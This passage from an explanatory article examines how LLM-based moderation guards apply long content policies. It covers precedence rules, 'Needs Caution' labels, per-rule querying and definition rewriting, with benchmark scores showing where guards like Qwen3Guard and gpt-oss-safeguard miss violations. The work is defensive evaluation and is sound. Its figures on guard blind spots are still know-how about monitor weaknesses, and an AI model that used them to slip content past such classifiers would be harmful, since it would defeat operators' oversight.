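The recipe site's operator could make the same mistake by typing "no alcohol" into a guard's prompt, seeing sensible verdicts on wine and beer, and launching the guard without deciding whether kombucha counts. The guard will then classify kombucha anyway, probably based on its prior, and its verdict may change after an upgrade.

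### Precedence rules

The easiest fix for overlapping categories is a rule for which one takes priority. In Llama Guard's original taxonomy, for example, the criminal planning category applied only when no other category did. OpenAI's guide also recommends stating priorities between conflicting rules. The recipe site could specify that anything breaking both rules counts as advertising.

The guard still has to apply a precedence rule correctly. SafePyramid's exceptions are a kind of precedence rule, since an exception overrides the rule it refers to, and the models often applied them when they shouldn't have. A simple tie-break between two categories is easier to apply, but each tie-break makes the policy longer and adds another rule the guard can misapply.

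A safer arrangement is to have the guard list every category that applies and let ordinary software pick the one with the highest priority. The guard doesn't need the priority order, so the operator can change it without affecting the guard's verdicts. The operator also keeps a record that the whisky advert broke two rules. This depends on a complete list, and the SafePyramid scores show that one is hard to get when the policy is long.

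A precedence rule determines which category takes priority when several apply. It does not help with kombucha, where it is unclear whether the category applies at all.

### A middle label

Some developers add a third verdict between "safe" and "unsafe" for undecided cases. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations in which annotators could mark ambiguous content as "Needs Caution". An operator can then block such content on a children's site and allow it on a site for adults, without changing the labels.

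The twelve trained annotators clearly had a use for the middle label, since they agreed only about 74% of the time even with regular audits and feedback. But the paper doesn't report how much the label improved a guard's verdicts.

Qwen3Guard has a similar label, "Controversial". *AdaGuard* counted both "Controversial" and "Unsafe" as flags, which should have raised Qwen3Guard's detection rate. The 8B version still caught only 26.2% of the violations on AdaptiveSafety and 2.2% on DynaBench, where most rules are unrelated to ordinary harm. A middle label helps only if the guard applies it to doubtful cases. Qwen3Guard kept to its own taxonomy and passed nearly all the DynaBench violations as safe, so sending "Controversial" cases to a human editor would not have caught them.

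Somebody also has to review the borderline cases, and the review queue is most useful as a list of definitions to fix. If kombucha recipes keep landing there, the operator is paying an editor to make the same decision repeatedly when one more sentence in the policy would settle it.

Ghosh and colleagues required annotators who chose the catch-all category "Other" to pick from a list of further risks or describe the hazard in their own words. The team later grouped these answers into nine new categories, including malware, manipulation and fraud. Adding these categories to the guard's prompt improved its binary verdicts on outside data that contained many of these risks. A catch-all category thus does less harm when annotators must explain what they put in it and someone regularly sorts their answers into new categories.

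### One rule per query

An operator can also avoid competition between categories by asking about each one separately, as Google's ShieldGemma does by design.

Zhang and colleagues ran SafePyramid in this form too. They grouped each rule with the parts of the policy that affected it, then asked about one rule at a time and combined the answers into a list. The table shows how often the list was exactly right, first with the whole policy in one prompt and then with one rule per query.

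| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% → 47.8% | 35.3% → 51.5% | 12.9% → 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% → 46.5% | 2.0% → 42.3% | 0.2% → 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% → 37.5% | 2.3% → 28.4% | 0.0% → 5.2% |

Separate queries produced large gains at L1 for both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. These models can apply a rule with an exception when the two appear side by side, but they fail to connect them in a policy of 29 rules. GPT-5.5 also improved at L1 but got worse at L0, so separate queries aren't always better. At L2, every model still failed on most conversations, which suggests that the models have trouble with the unfamiliar terms themselves.

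DynaGuard-8B can't return a list of rules, so it was tested only on this version. It got 6.5% of the lists exactly right at L0 and almost none at the higher levels. Its training on thousands of business rules evidently didn't prepare it for these policies.

Checking each rule separately takes 33 queries per conversation for an L2 policy, and false alarms add up. If a guard wrongly flags each unbroken rule 2% of the time, a text that breaks none of 30 rules still has a 45% chance of at least one flag. Jev, the hosted model in the *AdaGuard* comparison, gives each rule its own probability and reports every rule that scores 0.5 or more. It flagged 88% of the violations, but about 60% of the rules it reported weren't broken. A higher threshold might have worked better for long policies.

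### Choosing the applicable rules first

The L1 results suggest that a system could use less compute by finding the rules relevant to a text and checking it against only those rules and their exceptions. The researchers grouped the rules beforehand for SafePyramid's test, but a working system would have to group them itself.

Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by running models inside coding agents, which can split a task into steps and check their own work. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact list 38.0% of the time on its own and 40.4% inside the agent Claude Code. Most of the gain came at L1, where the score rose from 33.3% to 41.1%. The improvement is modest, and the method is likely far too slow and expensive for screening every post.

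Selecting rules also adds a source of error, because a guard can't enforce a rule that the selection step left out. If that step finds each relevant rule 95% of the time, it will find all six in a conversation that breaks six only about 74% of the time. A selector that relies on its prior might also leave out the alcohol rule for the chicken in wine, much as a small guard might fail to send that recipe on to a larger one. Operators should test the selection step separately, using texts that look unrelated to the rule they break.

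### Rewriting definitions from confused pairs

An operator with some labelled posts can count how often the guard confuses each pair of categories and rewrite the definitions of the pairs it confuses most. For the Arabic system's most common confusion, one added sentence would say that the category depends on whether the person who might get hurt is the writer or someone else. He and colleagues' test of an enriched codebook gives some support for this approach, although it doesn't separate the effect of the codebook's rules for confused cases from the effect of its examples.

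Each clarification makes the prompt longer, and Halterman and Keith warn that longer definitions can reduce one kind of error but increase another, because models handle long prompts less reliably. A definition written around one guard's mistakes may also not suit the next guard. The operator should therefore test the new wording on posts that weren't used to write it. A person should also confirm that it still matches the site's intended policy, because it is easy to raise a score by narrowing a rule until the guard's existing verdicts count as correct.

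When a case truly belongs to several categories, changing the taxonomy's structure is a better fix than rewording its definitions, which can't separate them. No definition of misinformation will exclude the political deepfake unless it excludes all deepfakes, which would defeat the definition's purpose. Since the three OWASP categories describe content, purpose and medium, a guard could answer a separate question about each instead of choosing between them. Ranucci and colleagues propose something similar for the European database, with a new mandatory field for the kind of rule a platform enforced, such as a commercial rule or a rule about harm. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it. For the whisky advert, the recipe site could likewise ask what the comment mentions and what its purpose is.
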